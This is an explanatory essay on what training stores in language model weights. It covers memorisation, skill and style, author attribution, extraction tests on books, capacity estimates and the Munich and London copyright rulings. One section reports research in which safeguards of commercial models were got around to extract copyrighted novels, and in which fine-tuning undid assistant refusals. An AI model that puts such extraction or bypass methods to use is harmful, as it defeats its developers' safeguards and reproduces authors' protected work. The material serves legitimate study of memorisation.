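# What training stores in a language model's weights: memory, skill, conditioning and the recognition of authors

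## What it means to say that weights store something

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts using a body of text. The weights stay fixed once training stops, so whatever the model can do without outside help, from reciting a poem to imitating a columnist, has to come from the weights and the prompt. Researchers know in detail how training adjusts the weights, but they disagree about whether the adjustments amount to pieces of the training texts, general procedures learned from them, or a leaning towards one of the many kinds of writer the model can already imitate.

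The disagreement has reached the courts. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) compare two rulings. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures Getty Images had sued over.

### How training changes the weights

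Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any sequence of tokens, the weights determine a probability for every possible next token. In an example from Lemley and Cooper, a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". To write, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. With the same weights, it can pick tokens in different ways. It may always take the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt should yield the same text every time. Or it may draw at random according to the probabilities, so that "Harry" sometimes leads to "Potter" and sometimes to "Truman".

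Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. For a passage x of T tokens that follows a prompt p:

P(x | p) = q(x₁ | p) × q(x₂ | p, x₁) × … × q(x_T | p, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, −(1/T) log P(x | p), and a lower loss means the model predicts the passage better. Training computes the loss on a batch of text, finds the direction in which changing each weight would reduce it, and moves the weights a small step in that direction. Nobody specifies what the network should keep, so it can store anything that makes the text more predictable, such as spelling, grammar, the plot of a famous book or its exact wording.

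In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as the works of one author. Updating every weight takes a lot of memory and computation, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For example, LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns by W + BA, where B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. That leaves about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

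In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of predicting existing text. A person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use reinforcement learning, along with fine-tuning, to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

### Why "stored" needs a test

One can point to the bits on a disk that hold a given sentence of a text file. Generally, no one can do this with a language model's weights, and Lemley and Cooper stress that this includes the people who build the models. A weight matrix is a grid of numbers, each of which may help predict many different texts.

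Researchers defend the word "store" as more than a metaphor. In information theory, a model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it, because the higher the probability the model assigns to the text, the fewer bits are needed to encode it. But a model will also assign high probability to a letter it has never seen if the letter is full of stock phrases. Low loss on a text can therefore mean either that the model has stored it or that the text is predictable, and telling which takes an experiment. Researchers use output tests to see what they can get the model to write, decoding tests to see what they can read from its internal activity, and intervention tests to see what happens when they alter part of the network.

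### The output test

Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, generated a near-exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given a short snippet from its opening. The copy matched the book 99.2% on simple measures of similarity, which chance cannot plausibly explain. The same procedure failed to reproduce Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model wrote plausible prose of its own, but that prose included a detail from the book that the prompt had not mentioned, the name of its hero, James Stark.

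A test of memorization needs a baseline even when the model reproduces a passage verbatim, because it can do so without having stored the passage. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case, in which the prompt supplies a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Capable models do this equally well for passages they trained on and passages they have never seen, so the copying is not evidence that the weights store the passage. Short passages raise the same problem less obviously. The researchers gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages in its training data, and about a quarter as often for comparable passages that it could not have seen. The matches on unseen passages occurred because the text was predictable,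 and a study without this comparison would have counted similar matches on training passages as memory.

Their remedy is to score matched text from outside the training data and to claim memorisation only when a training passage scores above a threshold set by those controls. For 50-token stretches of books and Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even a probability of 10⁻²⁷ over 50 tokens corresponds to a geometric average of about 29% per token, which is much better than guessing. A passage can exceed the threshold and still never appear in any practical number of samples.

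A model's failure to output a fact therefore proves little about whether its weights store it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model's internal scoring identifies the right answer perfectly, but the model is unlikely to generate that answer even once in repeated attempts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) profiled 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and estimated that the strongest encode over 95% of those facts. Most of the remaining errors were failures of recall, which were concentrated among rare facts and questions that reverse the direction in which a fact was learned.

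### The decoding test

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from these numbers. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes little more than a weighted sum. If the probe predicts the property well on new examples, the activations contain information about that property.

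This can reveal information that the output doesn't show. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which a model always chooses the first of two possible answers, although the score it gives the second always indicates which answer is correct. Anyone who looks only at the model's choices will wrongly conclude that it has no information about the question.

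But a probe is also trained, so the ability a researcher credits to the model may come from the probe. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard check: training the same kind of probe on random labels. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. If the difference is small, the probe's flexibility may explain the result. They also recommend simple probes, because a complex enough probe can find apparent structure even in a network with random weights.

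There is a bigger gap between a model containing information and using it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, named the disconnect between the probe and the model it examines as a main limitation of probing, and recent experiments support him. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations down into separate features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output substantially more often than deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe. Philosophers of mind have a similar concern. One of Harding's criteria for representation, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets them out, is that a system uses the information to perform its task. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information in a convenient format in one brain area explains no behaviour if nothing carries it to the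 rest of the system.

Activations depend on the prompt as well as on the weights, so detecting a property in them does not show that the weights store it. A probe that detects a first-person narrator has probably found something already in the text. A probe's result is evidence about storage only if the property is missing from the input, as an author's name is missing from an unsigned page.

### The intervention test

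An intervention changes the network and leaves the prompt alone. One version, amnesic probing, starts from a probe's direction w and subtracts from the activation h whatever lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If deleting information from a model lowers its performance on a task, that information probably contributed to the performance. Activation patching copies part of the activations from one input into the processing of another, to see whether the answer changes to match the first input. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

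These methods test whether a model uses information, which probes do not. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found that probes and patching could disagree. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activity corresponding to the objects, but patching that activity no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching it flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

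Interventions also have limits, which Barez and colleagues list. Deleting something may have no effect because the network holds the same information elsewhere, and a deletion that does have an effect may have damaged neighbouring information as well. Steering may succeed through a pathway that has little to do with how the model normally works. A component that strongly affects the recall of a fact may be only a small part of the mechanism that retrieves it, so finding that component doesn't show where the fact is stored.

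Researchers can also edit the weights directly. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) sorted directions in weight space by how sharply the loss curves along them, and removed those where it curves least. The models then recited much less training text but stayed coherent. They largely kept their ability to reason logically without numbers and to answer questions from a supplied text, but they got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts.

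### Memory, skill and conditioning

The curvature result is awkward for anyone who wants a single description of what training does, and three descriptions are in circulation.

On the memory account, training leaves information about particular texts in the weights, beyond what the general regularities of language would predict. A model recites a page because that page, or a near-duplicate, left a recoverable trace.

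On the skill account, training builds procedures that give correct answers for inputs that were not in the training data. A model adding two numbers that never appeared together in training is using such a procedure, because it has no stored answer to look up.

On the conditioning account, a pretrained model already represents many sources of text, and a prompt shifts its probabilities towards one of them. Fine-tuning is supposed to produce much the same shift but store it in the weights, so it lasts.

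All three can be true of different parts of one model. It might recite one novel, parse sentences that nobody has written before, and write like a sports reporter when the prompt looks like a match report. The boundaries between the three may not match intuition. The weight edits that suppressed recitation also damaged arithmetic, which seems like a typical skill.

### Writing in a manner and saying whose it is

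Authorship is a useful test of these accounts, because a writer's style is neither a single text nor a general rule of language. Researchers distinguish several tasks. Style control means making a model write in a chosen style. Authorship attribution means identifying who wrote a text, usually from a list of candidates with samples of their writing. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author.

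A model can succeed at attribution and verification with nothing about the author in its weights, because the samples are in the prompt and it may only need to compare them. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) test open-ended naming instead. They give a model a single text and ask who wrote it, with no candidates, writing samples, tools or web access. The name has to come from the weights, unless the text gives it away. Some of the test texts are peer reviews whose authorship was never public, so no model can have learned the answer by seeing a review next to its author's name.

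Writing in an author's style means going from an author to a text, and naming the author of a text is the reverse task. Many readers can recognise a favourite novelist within a page but could not write a passable paragraph in her style. A model trained only on unsigned manuscripts might be able to write in an author's style without being able to name the author.

### One novelist, four requests

Suppose a novelist has published eight books and has an unpublished ninth. Someone fine-tunes a general-purpose model on the eight and keeps a copy of the original model for comparison. They then ask the model to reproduce a passage from one of the eight, recall a fact about a plot, write a new scene in the novelist's style, and name the author of a page from the ninth book, which was not in its training data.

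The setup is close to real practice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, cut into self-contained excerpts, and then asked it for excerpts with new content. The researchers withheld the original passage used for comparison. In the rare cases where the model repeated the author's own words, they drew another sample.

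That precaution matters because the requests are easy to confuse. When *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on specific works, the scores for exact wording, writing style and plot rose together, to averages of around 0.95 or higher. A model that recites a page of the novelist's prose will also get full marks for style. Only a scene she never wrote can show whether the model can write in her style without copying her sentences.

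The ninth book also helps with the passage request, because it provides matched text that the model cannot have memorised. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original model has a loss of 3.0 on both a passage from the eight books and a page from the ninth. After fine-tuning, the loss is 1.1 on the passage and 2.6 on the unseen page. The drop of 0.4 on the unseen page reflects something general about her writing. The passage's loss drops by a further 1.5, which is specific to that book. These numbers don't show whether the 0.4 comes from a newly learned skill or from a shift towards a voice the model had already learned in pretraining.

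They also don't show when the text was stored. The eight books may well have been in the pretraining data, and Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning on one novelist's work can make a model reproduce text it learned in pretraining, including other people's books. So if the fine-tuned model recites a chapter and the original model does not, fine-tuning may have stored the chapter or only made it accessible. The plot fact is even harder to trace, because the model could have learned it from reviews and summaries without seeing the novel.

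Testing whether a model can name the author of an unsigned page needs a different kind of control. After long training on one writer, a model might answer with her name whatever page it receives, so the test has to include pages by other novelists. The result also depends on whether her name appeared in the fine-tuning data. If every example began with an instruction to write like her, the model was trained to produce her prose from her name, which is the reverse of what the test requires.

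## The view that training stores memories of the data

If a model recites a chapter of a novel from a prompt containing only the chapter's opening words, the rest must have come from the weights. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues note in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) that machine-learning researchers hardly dispute this inference. The memory account makes the broader claim that training leaves the data in the weights, exactly in some places and in compressed form in others, and that recitation reveals only part of what is stored.

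### Why rare examples call for memory

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect memorisation even when the only goal is accuracy on new examples. The argument starts from classifiers, programs that attach a label to each input. Deep-learning classifiers typically fit 95–100% of their training labels but get perhaps 50–80% of new examples right. The same algorithms fit over 90% of the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even when those labels are random. Feldman argues that such close fitting is often the best strategy available, although classical theory treats it as a fault because it means the model has absorbed noise.

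Suppose a collection of n photographs shows many kinds of bird. A few kinds make up most of the collection, while a long tail of others appear once or not at all. When a kind appears only once, the other photographs may give no clue to its label, so a classifier can label that photograph correctly only by memorising it. Memorising it improves accuracy on later pictures of that kind if the kind accounts for about one bird in n, but gains nothing if the kind never appears again. An algorithm can't tell from a single photograph which case applies, so one that avoids useless memorisation will also miss many kinds that come up again.

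Feldman defines memorisation by comparing two training runs. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S and a labelled example (xᵢ, yᵢ) in it:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i]

Here h is the trained model. A value near 1 means the model gets the label right if it trained on the example and wrong if it didn't. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the value exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.5.

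His main result puts a price on not memorising. In the simplest version:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen training examples the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of an item, and the ratio τ₁ is the average frequency of items that appear exactly once in n draws. Feldman calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, each once-seen example that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error. About 17% of the samples are seen only once, so a method that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best method, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

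Feldman cites differentially private training as supporting evidence. This method limits the effect any single example can have on the model, which prevents it from memorising individual labels. On two standard sets of digit images, models trained this way were 98% and 82.7% accurate, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. The comparison is only suggestive, because private training also adds noise.

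The theorem is about labels, and a model can memorise a photograph's label without being able to redraw the photograph. In a language model the closest equivalent to a label is the next token, so the argument applies most naturally to details that nothing else in the data predicts, such as the name of a minor character. It gives no reason for a model to store a page of ordinary prose word for word. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), also finds it unclear how far the theory's assumptions hold for typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the case for memory, arguing that a model can handle new combinations of rare items it has memorised, in which case some of what looks like skill depends on memory.

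### From snippets to whole books

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models would reproduce training text verbatim when given the words leading up to it. They later found that larger models memorised more, and that all models memorised more of the text that was repeated in the training data. Their method, which became standard, is to give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The extracts were short at first. The longest string Nasr and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT in 2023 was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

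Those studies mostly reported average rates over random samples of text, and the averages were small enough for technology companies to describe memorisation as a rare bug. Cooper and colleagues measured individual books instead. They tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They took a 50-token prompt starting at every tenth character of each book and calculated the probability that the model would continue it with exactly the next 50 tokens. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, and reported the share of each book's characters in extracted passages.

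Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly all of Orwell's *1984*. It had memorised 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, two models of similar size. For most of the 200 books the share was less than 2%, and for *Sandman Slim* it was under 0.4% in every model the researchers tabulated.

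Some of these figures depend heavily on the length of the prompt. The share for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers used 800 tokens of context instead of 50. To check that longer prompts weren't making any text predictable, they ran the same test on novels published after the Llama models were trained. In one of these novels, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of their threshold.

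Commercial models are harder to test, because outsiders can't see the probabilities and the developers train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Ahmed and colleagues tried thirteen books on four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, had it continue for as long as it would, and compared the result with the original. Only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words counted, and only if they came in the right order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start, while the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

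| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1's figure is low because it refused to continue past the first chapter, and the researchers point out that it may have memorised more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced over 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other runs on copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. The procedure failed at the first step for Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War* and for a novel published in July 2025, which none of the models could have trained on.

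The models often got the story right but not the words. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* scored 0%, yet it described the same encounter in the snow, with the right characters, in sentences George R. R. Martin never wrote. A supporter of the memory account would call this compressed storage. But the model could also have learned the scene from fans' summaries and discussions, so the score isn't enough to tell whether that's correct.

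Refusals also hide memories that are still in the weights. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced a lot of text from books, that the assistant version reproduced almost none, and that fine-tuning brought most of it back. Their headline figures include many short matches, though. After models were fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels, their output matched an average of 48.5% of each book by other authors, but about three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words, and just 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* was an exception, as runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of the book.

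### How many bits a weight can hold

Extraction shows that models store some texts, but it doesn't measure how much they store in total. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measure the total in bits. They divide the information a model has about its training data into generalisation, which is information about the process that produces such data, and unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular sample.

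To separate the two, they use a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. If θ is the reference model and θ̂ is the model under study, then the memorisation of a text x is

mem(x) = −log₂ p(x | θ) + log₂ max{p(x | θ̂), p(x | θ)}

The amount memorised is the number of bits saved when someone compressing x can use the trained model as well as the reference. If the reference gives a passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁴⁰, the trained model has memorised 160 bits of the passage. If the reference predicts the passage just as well as the trained model does, the trained model has memorised nothing, even if it can recite the passage fluently.

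The researchers measured the maximum by training small models on random strings, which have no regularities to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the number of strings grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of weights, about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of every weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the added precision stored no extra data.

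Other methods give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that models hold around 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead of random strings and got 0.78 to 0.83 bits. These studies measure different things because a random string tests raw storage, but a fact is useful only if the model can produce it in answer to a question. All the estimates depend on how well training packs information into the weights, so a better training method might store more.

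Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text with duplicates removed. The models memorised individual passages until they had nearly reached capacity. With more data than they could hold, they memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting new text. When trained on the largest datasets, the models completed training passages hardly more often than unseen passages, so generalisation accounted for practically all the successful extractions. These findings are compatible with the *Harry Potter* results, because the web is full of copies and quotations of famous books, and these experiments excluded such repetition.

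### One author's share

The capacity estimates can be used to estimate how much room a model has for one writer. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity is 8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over the training data, that is about 0.0019 bits per token.

Consider a prolific author with 2.7 million tokens in the training data, which is about two million words. An even split gives her 2.7 million × 0.00192 ≈ 5,200 bits, or roughly 650 bytes. That's about the length of a short paragraph of plain text, and the lower estimates leave her less:

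| Estimate of capacity | Bits per weight | Total for 8 billion weights | Even share for 2.7 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | about 650 bytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 16 billion bits | about 360 bytes |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | about 0.8 | 6.4 billion bits | about 145 bytes |

Even 650 bytes is a high estimate, because the same weights have to hold the grammar of every language the model writes and whatever procedures it uses for arithmetic or programming. The calculation also assumes that a rate measured on models with at most 20 million weights still applies to a model 400 times larger.

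If someone with a good general model of English needed only 2 more bits per token to reconstruct her exact words, which is an optimistic guess, her collected works would take 5.4 million bits, or 675 kilobytes. That's about a thousand times her share. On these assumptions, a model of this size can't hold verbatim copies of more than about a thousandth of its training text, so the literal version of the memory account, in which the weights contain all the data, is false.

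But nothing in training divides the capacity evenly. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has about 80,000 words, or roughly 105,000 tokens. If Llama 3.1 70B also trained on 15 trillion tokens, an even split would give the book about 220 bytes of the model's capacity. A verbatim copy at the same 2 bits per token needs about 26 kilobytes, over a hundred times as much, yet the model reproduces the book nearly perfectly. It has room for the copy because 26 kilobytes is less than a millionth of its total capacity.

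Repetition is the main reason for the imbalance. Each time a passage comes up in training, the weights move a little further towards predicting it, so a passage that appears on hundreds of websites moves them hundreds of times. Famous books are memorised more because they are repeated in quotations, study guides and pirated copies. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models they examined had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that many websites quote. Repetition would do little for an author whose two million words appear only once, on a blog that nobody quotes.

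Yet a model could hold something useful about her in 650 bytes if it stored a profile instead of a copy. The profile would record only how her writing differs from what the model would otherwise predict, using features it already needs to describe other writers, such as sentence length, favourite subjects, level of formality and punctuation habits. A feature with eight levels takes three bits, so 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits, could record over 1,700 features. To identify her, the model would also need to link the profile to her name. This calculation shows only that a profile would fit. Finding out whether models form such profiles takes experiments on style and attribution.

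### Where a memory might sit

Models of this kind are transformers, which alternate between two types of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward layers work as memories made of keys and values. Such a layer computes

FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·k_m)v_m

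where x is the activation at the current position, the keys kᵢ and values vᵢ are rows of the layer's two weight matrices, and f is a simple function that suppresses negative scores. The layer compares x with every key and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match. Geva and colleagues found that many keys responded to recognisable patterns in the training text, from particular phrases to general topics, and that values tended to favour particular next tokens. A key might respond to mentions of French landmarks, for example, while its value makes "Paris" more likely.

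This gives the memory account a plausible mechanism, although the output is a blend of values from many keys that match the input to some extent, rather than a single retrieved record. The formula also applies whatever the weights contain. A layer that carries out one step of a calculation has keys and values too, so describing a layer as a memory doesn't show that it stores pieces of the data.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where a language model's weights store individual facts. They gave a model a prompt about a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and added noise to the subject's words until the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. The most effective places included feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name. They treated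 such a layer as a key-value memory and slightly changed one weight matrix so that the subject's key led to a new value. After one such edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the question was rephrased.

Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that a successful edit doesn't establish where a fact is stored. They compared how strongly the restoration test pointed to each layer with how well an edit to that layer worked, and found almost no relation between the two. Edits often succeeded in layers where the test had found little. One explanation is that information about a subject passes through many layers on its way to the answer, and a strong enough change to any of them can override it. A successful edit therefore shows only that a layer can control the answer. This weakens the claim that each fact is stored in a specific place, but it doesn't affect the evidence from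 extraction, because a model can recite a book whose traces are spread over the whole network. The 2025 experiments that removed low-curvature directions from the weights are consistent with this, since they reduced recitation without locating any particular text.

### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

The Munich case began when GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training, but GEMA argued that the models' parameters stored the lyrics, while OpenAI replied that its models reflect statistical patterns from the whole dataset and don't store specific texts.

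On 11 November 2025 the court largely sided with GEMA. Simple requests had produced large parts of the lyrics almost word for word, and the judges thought the output too long and complex to be a coincidence. They didn't require GEMA to show where in the model the lyrics were. The weights store text as probability values, but the judges still counted this as reproduction because German and EU law cover reproduction "in any form", as Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains. The court also rejected OpenAI's defence that the law permits text and data mining, because it considered that the exception covers temporary analysis, not lasting copies inside a model.

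A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London had ruled on Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability had imported it into the United Kingdom. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, the judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, and that this model never had.

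The rulings conflict less directly than they seem to. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty had dropped its claim about the pictures the model produced. It had also dropped its claim about copying during training, because the evidence indicated that the training took place outside the United Kingdom. So the English judge didn't have to decide what near-identical outputs would imply, whereas the Munich judges based their decision on them. Results for one model and nine songs are also weak evidence about a different model and millions of photographs. The book experiments show that even a single model can memorise one work and hardly any of another.

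Neither ruling is final. OpenAI has appealed, and Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reported in April that the company still maintains its models store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve. The English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing at the Court of Appeal in 2026.

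Rath (2026) reported in July, in *Klage der Gema*, that the Munich court had ruled the same way again and ordered the music generator Suno to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges again treated memorisation in the model as reproduction and compared it to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still count as copies. The comparison suits a song that the model can play back, but it is misleading as a description of the whole model. A JPEG file keeps a recognisable version of the entire picture, while a language model keeps nothing recognisable of most of the pages it trained on.

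### What the memory account predicts for the novelist

In the example of the novelist with eight published books and an unpublished ninth, the memory account's clearest prediction is about the request for a passage. The fine-tuned model should best recite the text that training repeated most, and its loss should fall much further on the eight books than on the ninth. If the novelist is famous, the original model should already hold parts of her books.

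Storage space wouldn't prevent the model from learning the books during fine-tuning. Eight novels of 105,000 tokens each, at 2 bits per token, come to about 210 kilobytes. The single-matrix LoRA adapter described earlier has about 131,000 trainable numbers, which would hold 59 kilobytes at 3.6 bits each. If that rate applies to adapters, four adapters could hold all eight novels, and fine-tuning often adapts dozens of matrices.

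The account also predicts that the model will recall a plot fact better the more often it appeared in the training data. It should recall the hero's name, which appears throughout the book and its reviews, more reliably than the name of a neighbour mentioned once. Whether fine-tuning teaches such facts or only brings out ones the model already had is a separate dispute.

The memory view's prediction for a new scene in her style depends on what the model has stored. If it stored passages, the scene should be a patchwork of them, a search of the eight books should find runs of the same words, and the imitation should get worse the further the subject is from anything she has written about. If it stored a profile, it could write in her manner on any subject without copying her sentences. That would be hard to distinguish from a skill, so relying on profiles makes the memory view much harder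 to test.

Naming her from a page of the ninth book is the hardest task for a memory made of copies, because the page wasn't in the training data and the model has no copy to match it with. The model would have to recognise her from a character she has used before, a favourite phrase or a stored profile linked to her name. This view therefore predicts more success with authors whose signed work was common in pretraining. Even with them the model may fail, because a link from an author's name to her style may not work in reverse.

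## The view that training stores skills

On the skill account, training leaves procedures in a language model's weights, and these procedures let the model handle texts it has never seen. People mostly give models new texts, such as their own emails and code, and stored copies of training texts are no help with those.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He argued that telling a bad player every truth about a game won't make her a good one. He also argued that applying a fact intelligently takes know-how, so if know-how consisted of facts, applying one fact would require applying another, and so on forever. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts: someone who knows how to swim knows that some particular way of swimming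 is one she could use herself. A beginner can learn this fact from an instructor who points at a swimmer, and still sink, so they add that knowing how also requires grasping the fact in a practical way. Critics find this notion obscure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains, Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps the machine can execute. If she is right, both sides would look for much the same thing in a neural network, namely steps that the weights carry out.

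### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

The clearest example of such steps comes from a network small enough to analyze in detail. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 lands on 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

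A lookup table for this task needs an entry for each of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. The network trained on only 30% of the pairs, or about 3,830, so a table built from them would lack the other 8,900 or so. Treating 50 + 100 as 100 + 50 would fill some gaps, but only about 30% of the missing pairs have their mirror image in the training set. A random guess for any of the rest would have a 1 in 113 chance of being right. The trained network gets nearly all the missing pairs right.

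The network does this with trigonometry. Its first weights convert each input number a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113. These are the coordinates of a hand that moves k hours around the clock for each unit of a. In the main experiment the network relied on five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its attention and feed-forward layers then combine the coordinates of the two inputs:

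cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

Finally, the network scores every possible answer c:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where the αₖ are positive constants. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when c is the correct sum. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, while the correct one scores 5.

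Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions considerably worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. When they erased the ten directions in the feed-forward activations that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability.

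The network didn't use this procedure at first. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on pairs it hadn't seen, as a lookup table would. Its accuracy on those pairs jumped to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

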